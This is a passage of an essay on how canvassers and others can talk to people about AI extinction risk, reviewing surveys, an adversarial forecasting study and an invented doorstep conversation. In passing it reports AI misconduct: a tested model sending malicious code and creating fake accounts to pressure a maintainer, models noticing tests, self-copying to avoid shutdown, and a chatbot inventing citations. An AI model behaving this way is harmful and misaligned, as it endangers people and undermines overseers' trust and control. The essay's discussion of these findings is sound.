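The volunteer replied that "surprisingly open" meant voters would now accept, for example, that the companies don't understand how their own systems work or are moving too fast. It had never meant that voters agreed on the probability of extinction. Until recently, the volunteer had expected to hear that AI was a bubble or just predicted words. The volunteer thought a shared sense of alarm was enough for a political conversation, and that talk of everyone dying soon would only discourage people. Another comment continued the comparison, noting that UFO enthusiasts and astronomers can both campaign for better telescopes.

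This is a reasonable defence of the canvass as politics, but it means dropping the claim that voters accepted the argument about catastrophe. It also works only for policies that voters with either kind of worry support, such as safety testing. Someone who mainly fears corporate power might accept the government building the same systems, which would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of them. A commenter in the same discussion admits that a serious movement to stop AI altogether would divide the alliance, because a full stop would now cause a recession and threaten the jobs that many of these voters want to protect.

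For *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, a researcher and two friends surveyed 101 people face to face in New York and New Jersey, about half at their doors and most of the rest in parks. Almost everyone was worried about superhuman AI becoming too powerful to control. Of the 96 who gave an opinion on developing it, only two wanted companies to go ahead under current rules or as fast as possible.

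When the researcher asked whether people would vote for a politician who favoured "limits on developing more powerful AI", some who hated AI said they would be much less likely to, apparently because they missed the word "limits". An earlier wording mentioned "controls", and at least one person took it to mean that politicians would get control of the AIs. Others distrusted politicians whatever they promised. The researcher often had to decide which answer came closest to what someone had said.

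The objection probably doesn't apply to everyone. One participant in the discussion of the New York canvass found that ordinary people mainly ask whether AI will take their jobs and whether it will take over the world, although they take the first more seriously. People who ask the second have clearly thought of machines escaping human control, if only because of films. A canvasser can't tell from a nod whether a listener has thought of this before, and none of these accounts mentions asking people to explain the danger in their own words.

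### An hour at Harvard

The most carefully measured discussion took place at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for about 13 more. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed identical anonymous surveys at the start and the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

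In the surveys, people chose one of seven ranges to estimate how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate, taking the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because the median can only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

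The final figure of 70% mostly reflects who attended. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. Their median answer was 5% and their average was 16.2%. The Harvard audience was already at three times that average before Soares spoke.

The change was largest among people who were new to the subject. Estimates rose by 12 percentage points on average among the 15 people who had heard a little about AI risk, by 10 points among the 31 with moderate knowledge, and by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Among the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers didn't simply have more room to rise.

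However, attendees reported their prior knowledge only at the end of the event. Someone who had just heard several striking new arguments may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would create part of the pattern. The newcomers may also have felt more pressure to go along with the speaker. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, though the anonymous surveys make this less worrying.

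Nobody surveyed the audience again. In the experiments with persuasive AI systems on British politics, only about 36–42% of the change remained after a month. If the Harvard change faded at the same rate, about 2.5 of the 6.4 points would remain after a month. The evening consisted mostly of arguments, which also moved people in those experiments.

### When citizens deliberate

The Harvard audience heard counterarguments from the moderator, but organisers of citizens' deliberations try much harder to be balanced. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes one method, deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers poll a random sample of citizens, then give them balanced reading material to discuss in small groups and let them question experts who disagree with each other. Afterwards, they poll the participants again. Average opinions often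 change substantially, and people learn more about the subject. Because participants hear both sides, such a change is better evidence of what informed people would think than one after a single advocate's talk.

No deliberation of this kind seems to have measured belief in AI catastrophe. The closest case is a workshop on AI regulation held in December 2024 by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that participants gave their opinions on five statements before and after the discussion. Thirty percent changed their opinion on the statement that the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. The researchers took this fairly low figure as a sign of entrenched views, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the 30% had reconsidered. The statement also addresses a very different question from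 whether AI could end humanity.

### When people say they changed their minds

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, almost all chosen from those who had submitted papers to two major conferences. Gates asked when they expected very capable AI, then asked what they thought of two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. These interviews come closer to deep canvassing than anything else on AI risk, because each researcher could explain their views at length in private. However, Gates presented arguments, whereas a canvasser would tell a story.

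*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that five to six months after their interviews, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Of the 86 people contacted, 82 replied, according to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. The same analysis found a possible sign that people new to the subject were more likely to report a lasting effect, which would fit the Harvard results.

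However, the question about beliefs allowed only yes or no, so a researcher could answer yes after becoming more worried or after finding the arguments weaker than expected. Some may also have said yes out of politeness, since the email came from the person who had interviewed them. The answers from the 15% who reported a new activity at work, about a dozen people, are a little more convincing, because it is harder to invent such an activity than a vague effect on one's beliefs. Surprisingly, none of them had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

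Gates also asked 58 people at the time whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41%) said they had. That share is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. In the transcripts, which provide some more direct evidence, 30 people said at some point that AI with such general abilities would never exist, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Four of the nine put it more than 200 years away, so the concession was often small.

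Evidence from chatbots built to explain AI risk is much weaker. *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, 2025) describes a chatbot that answers people's objections to the idea that AI could kill everyone. After a message, it asks how helpful the answer was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. Samin doesn't give the top of the scale, but he later mentions people answering "0/10", which suggests that it was 10. The median rating would then be the midpoint of the scale.

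Halfway is hard to interpret here because a user can find an answer helpful without changing their mind. At least one person gave a zero because they already agreed. Samin worries that users who gave ratings may differ from those who didn't. One reader also found that the chatbot had cited a figure and a passage that weren't in the paper it named, and Samin acknowledged that it makes up links. Any users who changed their minds may therefore have done so partly for bad reasons.

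Even an accurate rating of changed minds would not show whether Samin's users did anything about AI risk afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations as well as opinions because earlier research had found that an AI's effect on what people think can differ from its effect on what they do.

Public commitments are harder to fake. The campaign group ControlAI has been briefing British lawmakers about extinction risk. Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the group had briefed more than 150 by February 2026 and that 112 had supported its campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) reports that 125 had signed a statement recognising the risk within sixteen months of the campaign's start in December 2024. The paper declares a conflict of interest because its authors belong to a community that works with ControlAI.

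The 112 who signed are nearly three-quarters of 150, but this overstates the share of lawmakers that a briefing would persuade. ControlAI emails politicians it doesn't know, and those who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the message. Some would have signed without a briefing. Still, the signatures show that a fair number of politicians will put their names to a statement about extinction, which is a more definite act than agreeing with a canvasser.

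### Eight weeks between opponents

The longest conversations took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Eleven were worried, and most of these were AI safety researchers. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the participants read background material, debated on an online forum and held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls in pairs. On the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

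Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to respond to the dangers of AI after GPT-4's release. Another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without wiping people out, which didn't count as a catastrophe under the definition.

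Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They differed over what counts as good evidence. The worried participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics distrusted such arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. One of the best test questions they found was whether an evaluation group would discover by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair.

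People who take part in adversarial collaborations seldom give up their original position. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent on a disputed question said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Many came to understand more precisely where each side was right.

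A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* said that an argument is probably not a good one if it barely changes the minds of clever people chosen for their forecasting record. That deserves some weight, but these forecasters' record on AI has since turned out to be poor. The institute recruited the sceptics from an earlier tournament, in which superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. However, its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions settled by mid-2025,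 which also covered subjects such as climate technology. The sceptics' small change of view is therefore weak evidence about who was right.

### Why newcomers move and opponents hardly do

The studies differ so much in who took part and what they measured that their results can't be ranked on one scale.

| Conversation | Who took part | Time spent | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvass for Alex Bores | New York voters, many of whom had stopped for a flyer | At most about 15 minutes on average | Canvasser's own judgment | 4–8 "persuasive" talks an hour |
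| Street interviews, Chicago to Berkeley | People the interviewer met | Not reported | Interviewer's impression | Nearly all worried once prompted |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a public event | About an hour | Probability, same evening | Average 50.5% to 56.9% |
| vTaiwan workshop | Members of the public | One workshop | Opinions on five statements | 30% changed on one of them |
| Shermohammed and Gates | 97 AI researchers | One long interview | Own report after 5–6 months | 51% reported a lasting effect |
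| Samin | 24 ratings from chatbot users | Not reported | Own rating of the answer | Median 5, probably out of 10 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 22 informed opponents | 31 and 80 hours (medians) | Probability after 8 weeks | 0.10% to 0.12%; 25% to 20% |

Part of the contrast comes from how change was measured. Gates's researchers only had to say that something in their beliefs had changed. If any change in a forecaster's number counts, the forecasters look easier to move than the Harvard audience, since at least 15 of the 22 (68%) changed theirs, compared with 39% of the audience. But a change from 0.10% to 0.12% is very small, and on the Harvard survey both numbers would fall in the lowest range, "Under 5%".

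Percentage points also make people in the middle of the scale look easier to persuade than people near the ends. A fairer comparison uses odds:

odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

strength of the change = odds afterwards ÷ odds before

The Harvard average of 50.5% corresponds to odds of about 1.02, and 56.9% to about 1.32, so the odds grew by a factor of about 1.3. The median sceptic's odds grew by a factor of 1.2. If someone who started at 0.10% had found the Harvard event exactly as convincing as the average listener did, they would have ended at only 0.13%. (This compares an average with a median, and the sceptics' average actually fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it is only a rough illustration.)

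The forecasters still look much harder to persuade than the Harvard audience, because they spent weeks on the subject and the audience spent an hour. The median sceptic's odds would have had to grow about 200-fold to get from 0.12% to the worried group's 20%.

The best explanation is probably that an argument is most persuasive when people first hear it. The institute had chosen sceptics who still put the risk of extinction below 1% after a tournament that rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments. Anyone the usual case could easily persuade had a chance to change their mind before the eight weeks began. At Harvard, by contrast, some people were hearing the case in detail for the first time. The differences within that audience support this explanation, since everyone there heard the same speaker and answered the same questions.

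The forecasters also heard strong arguments from both sides, which could partly cancel out, while the Harvard event mainly covered one side's case. A newcomer who later meets a good sceptic may move back towards their original view. The large changes among newcomers therefore partly reflect how little they had heard, and a canvasser shouldn't treat them as evidence that the argument would survive a longer discussion.

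An informed sceptic may still agree with more worried people about policy. One sceptic in the forecasting project wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A canvasser who spent the conversation trying to raise that person's estimate would miss this agreement.

Who is talking may also matter. For both groups of forecasters, one of the most informative signs would be whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would infer that those they trust had learned something important, though a wish to fit in could also explain it. Either way, a worried stranger seems a poor choice to persuade a committed sceptic, and a colleague who used to share the sceptic's doubts might do better.

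## Holding the conversation about AI risk, step by step

A canvasser discussing AI risk with a stranger can keep most of the deep canvassing script, but needs a different kind of story and has more to explain. Nobody has tested the version below as a whole. Trials on other subjects support some of its steps, campaigners' reports support others, and the rest are based on judgment, so a group that uses it should expect to rewrite it.

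### The steps

| Step | Possible wording | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose one aim | None, since this comes before the conversation | Judgment |
| 2. Ask for a view and a rating | "From 0 to 10, how much would you support …?" | Scripts that worked in trials, but no separate test |
| 3. Ask for reasons on both sides and restate them | "So the main thing for you is … Is that right?" | Field reports |
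| 4. Tell how you came to your view, then ask for a related experience | "I used to think this was silly. What changed was …" | Trials on other subjects for the speaker's story, judgment for the rest |
| 5. Offer one or two facts | "Here's where I read it, and here's what it doesn't show." | Online trials for using facts, judgment for how many |
| 6. Take up the doubt | "You're right that … Where I see it differently is …" | One field test on vaccines |
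| 7. Ask for the rating again | "Where would you put yourself now?" | Scripts that worked in trials, but no separate test |
| 8. Agree on a next step or stop | "Do you want to read it yourself, or shall we leave it?" | Judgment and field reports |

What a canvasser asks people to rate depends on the aim of the conversation. A canvasser who wants support for a policy should ask about one specific measure. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that conservatives were grudgingly willing to accept regulation, but preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals also liked the measures but expected companies to flout them. One woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

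The canvasser asks for reasons on both sides because people who defend only their own side may come to hold it more firmly. The canvasser then restates what the person said until the person agrees that the restatement is accurate. Good listening did not make a story more persuasive in the trial by Santoro and colleagues, so the main reason to restate is to find out what kind of conversation the person needs. Someone who thinks AI is harmless needs a different conversation from someone who is frightened and feels helpless.

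For the fourth step, the best evidence comes from an experiment on genetically modified crops. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, showed 727 American adults one of three videos of Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had opposed the crops before coming to support them. In one video he only explained their benefits. In another he also said that he had changed his mind, and in the third he explained how. The second and third videos shifted attitudes more than the first. The second worked as well as the more detailed third, according to the University of Exeter's *Controversial science critics who turn into believers can sway others, research shows*.

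Viewers found Lynas's arguments stronger because he had changed his mind, though they did not trust him more. So the story should include the reason for the change as well as the feeling. The experiment measured attitudes only within a single online survey. Most Americans also knew little about these crops, so the effect may be smaller on a subject where people have taken sides. Many people who worry about AI can truthfully tell a story about changing their minds. Mike's *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi* states his earlier view in its title. Those who never doubted the risk should tell some other true story.

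The question about the listener's own experience is optional, as it seems to be in canvassing about immigrants. For AI, the canvasser could ask whether the person has ever had to decide whether to believe a warning, and has to be ready to hear about a false alarm.

Doctors have tried something close to the sixth step. In *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025) worked with 30 Romanian general practitioners and 334 patients who were hesitant about a vaccine. One group of doctors learned to draw out the patient's concern, affirm whatever was reasonable in it, explain what was mistaken, and only then give facts. A second group learned motivational interviewing, in which the doctor asks permission before offering information and doesn't refute anything. A third group had no training.

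Neither affirming and then refuting nor motivational interviewing clearly improved attitudes once the researchers adjusted for how hesitant patients were at the start. Attitudes had improved most among patients whose doctors affirmed and then refuted, but those patients had also started out the most hesitant. They were still more willing to get vaccinated than the patients of untrained doctors, while more patients in the motivational interviewing group made an appointment. Patients also have reasons to trust their doctor on vaccines that don't apply to a volunteer talking about AI.

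### An invented conversation

The conversation below is invented. Elena, who once talked with Tom about immigration, returns to his doorstep in December 2026. She wants to strengthen support for one policy, so she asks whether the government should stop companies from building more powerful AI until independent testers are satisfied that people can control it.

Tom says, "Three." Elena asks why he chose 3, and he says he tried an AI system at work and it made up part numbers. "It guesses the next word," he says. "My phone's done that for years." Elena then asks why he didn't choose 0. He thinks about it and says, "I don't like that the people selling it are the ones checking it."

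"So it's a word-guesser and it won't take over," says Elena, "but you wouldn't let the company mark its own homework. Is that right?"

"More or less. I never said who I'd trust to mark it."

Elena says she would also have given a 2 a year ago. "I thought it was a film plot. Then in September a researcher at Anthropic, one of the big AI companies, quit and said this could kill everybody. I thought there's always someone who says that. But the head of alignment science there, who works on getting AI to do what people intend, puts the chance of that above one in ten within ten years. He says today's systems are low risk, and he still works there. I was in the car outside my mother's when I read that, and I didn't go in for a while." She asks Tom if he has ever had to decide whether to believe a warning.

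Tom laughs. "The millennium bug. My brother-in-law bought a generator and two hundred tins of beans. Nothing happened. We were eating beans till 2003."

"This could be the beans again," says Elena. "I can't rule that out."

"Mind you," says Tom, "there was a fellow at the plant who spent all of '99 rewriting the payroll." Neither of them says more about it.

She asks if she can tell him what made her doubt the comparison with a phone, and he says, "Go on." In July, she says, a British government institute was testing one of Anthropic's models with internet access. The model sent malicious code to a real software project, then made fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm came of it and that newer models do this less, although those models also say more often that they think they're in a test.

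"Did they have the safety stuff on?"

"Not the part that's meant to stop it hacking."

"So they took the guard off the machine and it cut somebody."

"That's fair," says Elena. "I shouldn't use it to predict what the one at your work will do. But I think it shows that guessing words can turn into doing things, once somebody connects it up."

"All right. It's not my phone, then." But Tom hasn't finished. "Say we stop. The Chinese won't."

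"I don't have a good answer to that. I'd want an agreement with them, with inspections, and I don't know whether we'd get one."

"Then I'd want that first."

Elena asks for his number again. "Four," he says. "Seven if China signs." She asks how he would explain the problem to his brother-in-law. "They're building something that does things nobody asked for, and they're checking it themselves." He looks down the street. "He'll only buy more beans." She offers him a sheet with the title of the institute's report. He says he might look at it, and she thanks him and goes.

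The facts in Elena's story are real. *So where's this AI thing going*, a public explainer, mentions the statement Jacob Coxon made when he resigned from Anthropic, and the Center for AI Safety reported Evan Hubinger's estimate in its September newsletter. The UK AI Security Institute published its account of the test in October. The move from 3 to 4 means little, because Tom may just be polite. Elena has learned more from the 7. Tom's main objection is that an American halt might be one-sided, and another ten minutes on how dangerous AI is would not have addressed it.

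### Jobs or extinction first

Campaigners disagree about whether to open with extinction or with risks closer to people's daily lives. The evidence is better for starting with daily life. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

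They give three reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The first is shaky because Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce a classic experiment on reminders of death. The third is more convincing. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although nobody had lived through such a war. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people then alive remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

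Soares argues the opposite in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* He says that people who lead with a problem they consider secondary tend to sound slightly off, and that listeners notice. He recalls dinners where guests who were worried about AI brought up terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of AI that improves itself and wipes everyone out. Soares also thinks there may be too little time to persuade people in stages. His evidence is a selection of his own meetings with politicians, which is weak evidence about voters. But his argument that the problems have different remedies doesn't depend on those meetings. Someone who joins a campaign to protect jobs may be content with retraining and a tax on automation.

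Unlike a leaflet, a canvasser can let the other person choose where to start. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* suggests listening for everyday worries that lead to the larger one about AI. For example, it says that fear of unemployment is often a fear of losing control over one's life. That may be true of some people, but others may only be worried about paying the mortgage. It seems best to say in the first minute that catastrophe is the reason for the visit, and then talk about jobs for as long as the person wants to. Present harms don't always interest people. Engagious found that the claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly because users didn't think it was happening to them.

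### A number, a story and how many facts

Giving a probability makes the disagreement visible, since "serious risk" can mean 2% to one person and 60% to another. A speaker who avoids giving one may also seem to be hiding something. But a volunteer's figure carries little authority, and the conversation can easily turn into an argument about it. A speaker who can't choose between 20% and 60% can also sound as if they doubt there is a problem at all, even though either figure would be alarming.

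Asking the listener for a probability can also have odd results. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 people in total. Respondents gave a probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or something close to it, read one of eleven texts, and gave a probability again. In the first poll, many more people lowered their figure than raised it. AI Impacts, the research group behind the polls, calls them small and scrappy and found the results very confusing. Perhaps people think harder the second time. A canvasser can avoid the problem by asking the listener to rate a policy instead. If the listener asks for the canvasser's own probability, the canvasser should give it and mention how widely experts differ.

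The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, quotes Joshua Kalla as saying that the canvasser's personal story is the most important one. "It doesn't matter who the canvasser is," he said. "What matters is that it's a really good story." This suggests that speakers should tell the story of how they themselves came to worry about AI, though Kalla was talking about subjects where canvassers usually know someone affected.

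One alternative is to tell the story of someone AI has already harmed. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for AI regulation rose following news about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, a rise that warnings of extinction had never produced. But such stories are about chatbots and children, so a listener moved by one may reasonably want age limits. Telling someone else's story also raises ethical problems that telling one's own does not.

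The other alternative is a story set in the future. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people read one of four short texts about AI risk. A fictional account of people gradually losing control of AI raised reported concern by 1.88 points on a scale from −1 to 3, compared with 1.24 for an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals. With 25 readers per text, a difference like this could easily be due to chance. The scale also had three options for "more concerned" and only one for "less". A speaker who uses a story should say that it is made up, which is likely to raise the first of the doubts below.

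How many facts to offer depends on the setting. In online experiments, AI systems that made more claims persuaded more, but most of the effect faded, and people can't check thirty claims during a doorstep conversation. *How to talk to people about AI threat* advises telling people only what they want to learn at that moment. One or two facts are enough for a person who hasn't asked for any. Somebody who has never heard why researchers expect trouble may want a proper explanation, which would take more than two.

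### Four common doubts

In one survey, 26% of respondents disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a follow-up survey that asked a new sample to explain their answers in their own words. A canvasser should also ask for an explanation before replying, because people can say "science fiction" and mean quite different things.

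Some people mean that the idea comes from films. ControlAI's *Handling Common Reactions* suggests acknowledging this, showing what AI can already do, and giving examples of experts who wrongly called a technology impossible. One example is an IBM chairman's supposed claim in 1943 that the world needed about five computers, but there is no good evidence that he said it. A doubter who looks it up will trust the rest of the conversation less. The examples also prove little, since plenty of technologies that people called impossible never arrived. A better reply is that the films are no evidence either way. The films may even help a little, since Engagious found that the subject's Hollywood feel gave people a familiar reference point.

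Others mean that people always panic about new technology and nothing happens. Wilson heard this often from friends and family, and had some success replying that no law of nature guarantees humans will always pull through. Wilson also pointed out that people reduced the danger of nuclear weapons partly because they worried about it. The doubter still has a point, because a long record of false alarms is a good reason to start with a low estimate. Many AI researchers also put the risk low; the median answer in the 2023 survey was 5%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly and stay under human control.

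*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that among 111 AI experts, those least familiar with safety research were the least concerned. This doesn't settle who is right. The less concerned experts may not have heard the arguments, or people who find the arguments convincing may go on to read more of them.

"It only predicts words" is roughly true of the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further by rewarding it for completing tasks, and connect it to tools that act on its output. As Kestin and Soares note, AI systems have become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad and have made new contributions to theoretical physics, so predicting words is compatible with great ability. A careful doubter will point out that ability doesn't imply a motive to do harm. Wilson answers that a system can cause harm without malice if it pursues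 a goal too literally, or if it protects itself because being switched off would stop it from reaching the goal.

At the Harvard event, Kestin raised a good point on the doubter's side. Models trained on human writing may understand what people want better than earlier kinds of AI would have. But understanding may not be enough. The model in Elena's example carried out the attack, even though it often described such attacks as harmful when the UK AI Security Institute asked it about them separately.

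The doubt about other countries is the hardest to answer, and people can hold it while accepting the danger. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese model anyone can download was about three months behind the best public American ones. If American companies stopped alone, that gap would soon close. So the speaker should concede that a one-sided halt could fail and talk about agreements instead. There are some signs of interest on the Chinese side. In November, an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But the essay doesn't commit China to a treaty with inspections, and a person can understand all this and still prefer to keep racing.

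PauseAI's *Take action* answers the last doubt, that nothing I do matters, by telling readers that their actions matter more than they think. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who said he could do nothing to control AI, would be right to want some figures. *Gears for political races* estimates that an hour of talking to voters can gain a candidate about a third of a vote. At that rate, changing a race by a thousand votes would take 3,000 hours, or 100 volunteers for 30 hours each. One person's share is tiny, but a group could put in that many hours in a close primary. The winner still might not make AI any safer. Telling someone that one letter or one evening will probably change nothing, and offering them something that takes ten minutes, is more honest than promising that they can save the world.

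### How it goes wrong

Questions can start to feel like a trap, as the cycling activist's step-by-step questions may have to some people. Someone who sees where the questions lead will give shorter answers or ask what the canvasser's point is. The canvasser should then stop asking questions, state the point, and let the person disagree with it directly.

It is easy to start lecturing, because AI risk takes some explaining. A partner who listens in can check whether the other person is still doing most of the talking. *How to talk to people about AI threat* gives repetition as another sign of lecturing, and advises speakers who notice they are repeating themselves to pause and work out why. Yet the same guide tells speakers to assume that a doubter is intelligent but unaware of some facts. This is kinder than assuming stupidity, but it encourages lecturing and is sometimes wrong. The sceptical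 forecasters who spent eight weeks on the subject could summarise the worried side's case well and still rejected it.

Agreement in words only is harder to notice because it feels like success. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* recommends acknowledging a person's point and then building a "bridge" to one's core message. Politicians do this in interviews, and a listener may nod along without getting an answer. Elena's question about the brother-in-law is one check, since someone who has only been nodding will struggle to explain the problem to another person. Sudden certainty is another warning sign. Kestin and Soares report that people at Harvard who had known little about AI risk became much more confident in their estimates within about an hour, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. They may well have learned something, but an hour with one main speaker is a weak basis for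 that much added confidence.

The last failure is to frighten people and leave. They may go quiet, make a joke and close the door, or ask what they are supposed to do. The Center for AI Safety warns that people who hear no source of hope end up hopeless. *So where's this AI thing going* describes its approach as "bitter medicine with just a little sugar", enough to let people keep thinking about the subject. In a short conversation, the canvasser could mention what governments and researchers are already doing, without pretending that it's enough. If someone is visibly upset, the canvasser should drop the second rating and the leaflet and talk with them about how they feel.

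### Friends and family

Most of the script has to be dropped when you talk with people you know. A question like "from 0 to 10, how much would you support" will sound strange to your sister. The useful parts are asking what she thinks before saying what you think, telling her what changed your mind, and admitting what you don't know.

AI may come up in conversation without anyone planning it. *How to talk AI around the Thanksgiving table* (Roose and Newton, 2026), from NPR, covers how families can have a productive, fact-based conversation when the topic comes up at dinner. But a large family dinner is a poor place for that conversation, because people who have taken a position in front of their relatives will want to defend it. It is easier to ask one of them about it alone later, perhaps while washing up.

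The subject can come up again, so no single conversation has to reach a conclusion. A speaker can make one point in November and answer the objection to it in January, after looking something up. The speaker can also come back and say, "I checked, and you were right about that," which canvassers hardly ever get to do. But a subject that comes up at every meal may become unwelcome, so after two conversations it is probably best to wait until the other person raises it.

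Friends also know your motives and history. If they remember you laughing at the idea two years ago, they can judge whether your change of mind is genuine, which a stranger can't do. They may also remember your earlier enthusiasms and doubt this one because of them. And they will notice if you want something from them. PauseAI encourages supporters to talk to the people in their lives, answer their questions and "get them to act". Friends already talk and answer each other's questions, but trying to get a friend to act can make them feel like a recruit. If you're going to a meeting about AI, you can say so and ask whether they want to come. If they say no, you can go without them.

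## Persuading honestly

A canvasser who tells Tom a moving story about AI may be bypassing his judgment when she should be appealing to it. Some people would call that manipulation, even if the story were true. The worry is more serious for AI risk than for immigration, because a canvasser who talks about Luis mostly wants Tom to care about somebody, while one who talks about catastrophe may want him to believe a forecast.

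### The case against stories

The objection is that stories persuade partly because people argue back less while they listen, but people should believe a forecast only as far as the evidence supports it. So a canvasser who uses a story to make an AI catastrophe seem more probable gets people to believe the forecast without the thinking it needs.

Deep canvassers can hardly deny the first premise, since their own theory is that stories meet less resistance. Krause and Rucker (2020), in *Strategic Storytelling*, found that telling a story can weaken a good argument. In one experiment, 34% of people who read strong facts agreed to give their email address, compared with 18% of those who read the same facts inside a story. Readers absorbed in a story probably examine the facts less, so strong facts persuade them less and weak ones escape criticism. Krause suggested that stories may help most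 when the speaker's arguments are weak.

But stories seem to change factual beliefs less than the objection implies. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an AI system try to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale when the system used evidence, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning and it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead.

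The second premise is right about probability, but people also have to decide how much risk they will accept, and evidence alone can't settle that. A story can help someone picture what a loss would mean, but a danger that is easy to picture can also seem more likely.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. A true story that contains no reason fits neither description, and the objection applies best to stories of this kind.

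### Would it work for a false claim?

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls a technique a *symmetric weapon* if it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, and an *asymmetric weapon* if it works better for those who are right. He counts storytelling as symmetric and logical debate as asymmetric. If a health agency makes a touching documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, a tobacco company can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by research the company paid for. Alexander expects both films to be equally convincing, whatever the facts are.

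Suppose a canvasser who wants faster AI development visits Tom a week after Elena did. He talks about his sister, who has a disease that no drug can treat, and asks Tom about a time he had to wait for help. Tom might well move towards the canvasser's view. The method would work for either Elena or this man, even though they can't both be right about a pause.

Facts don't automatically favour the truth either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk with an AI system that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The system, which was allowed to lie, raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size was not significant. When the researchers told a version of the system to use only accurate claims,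 it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

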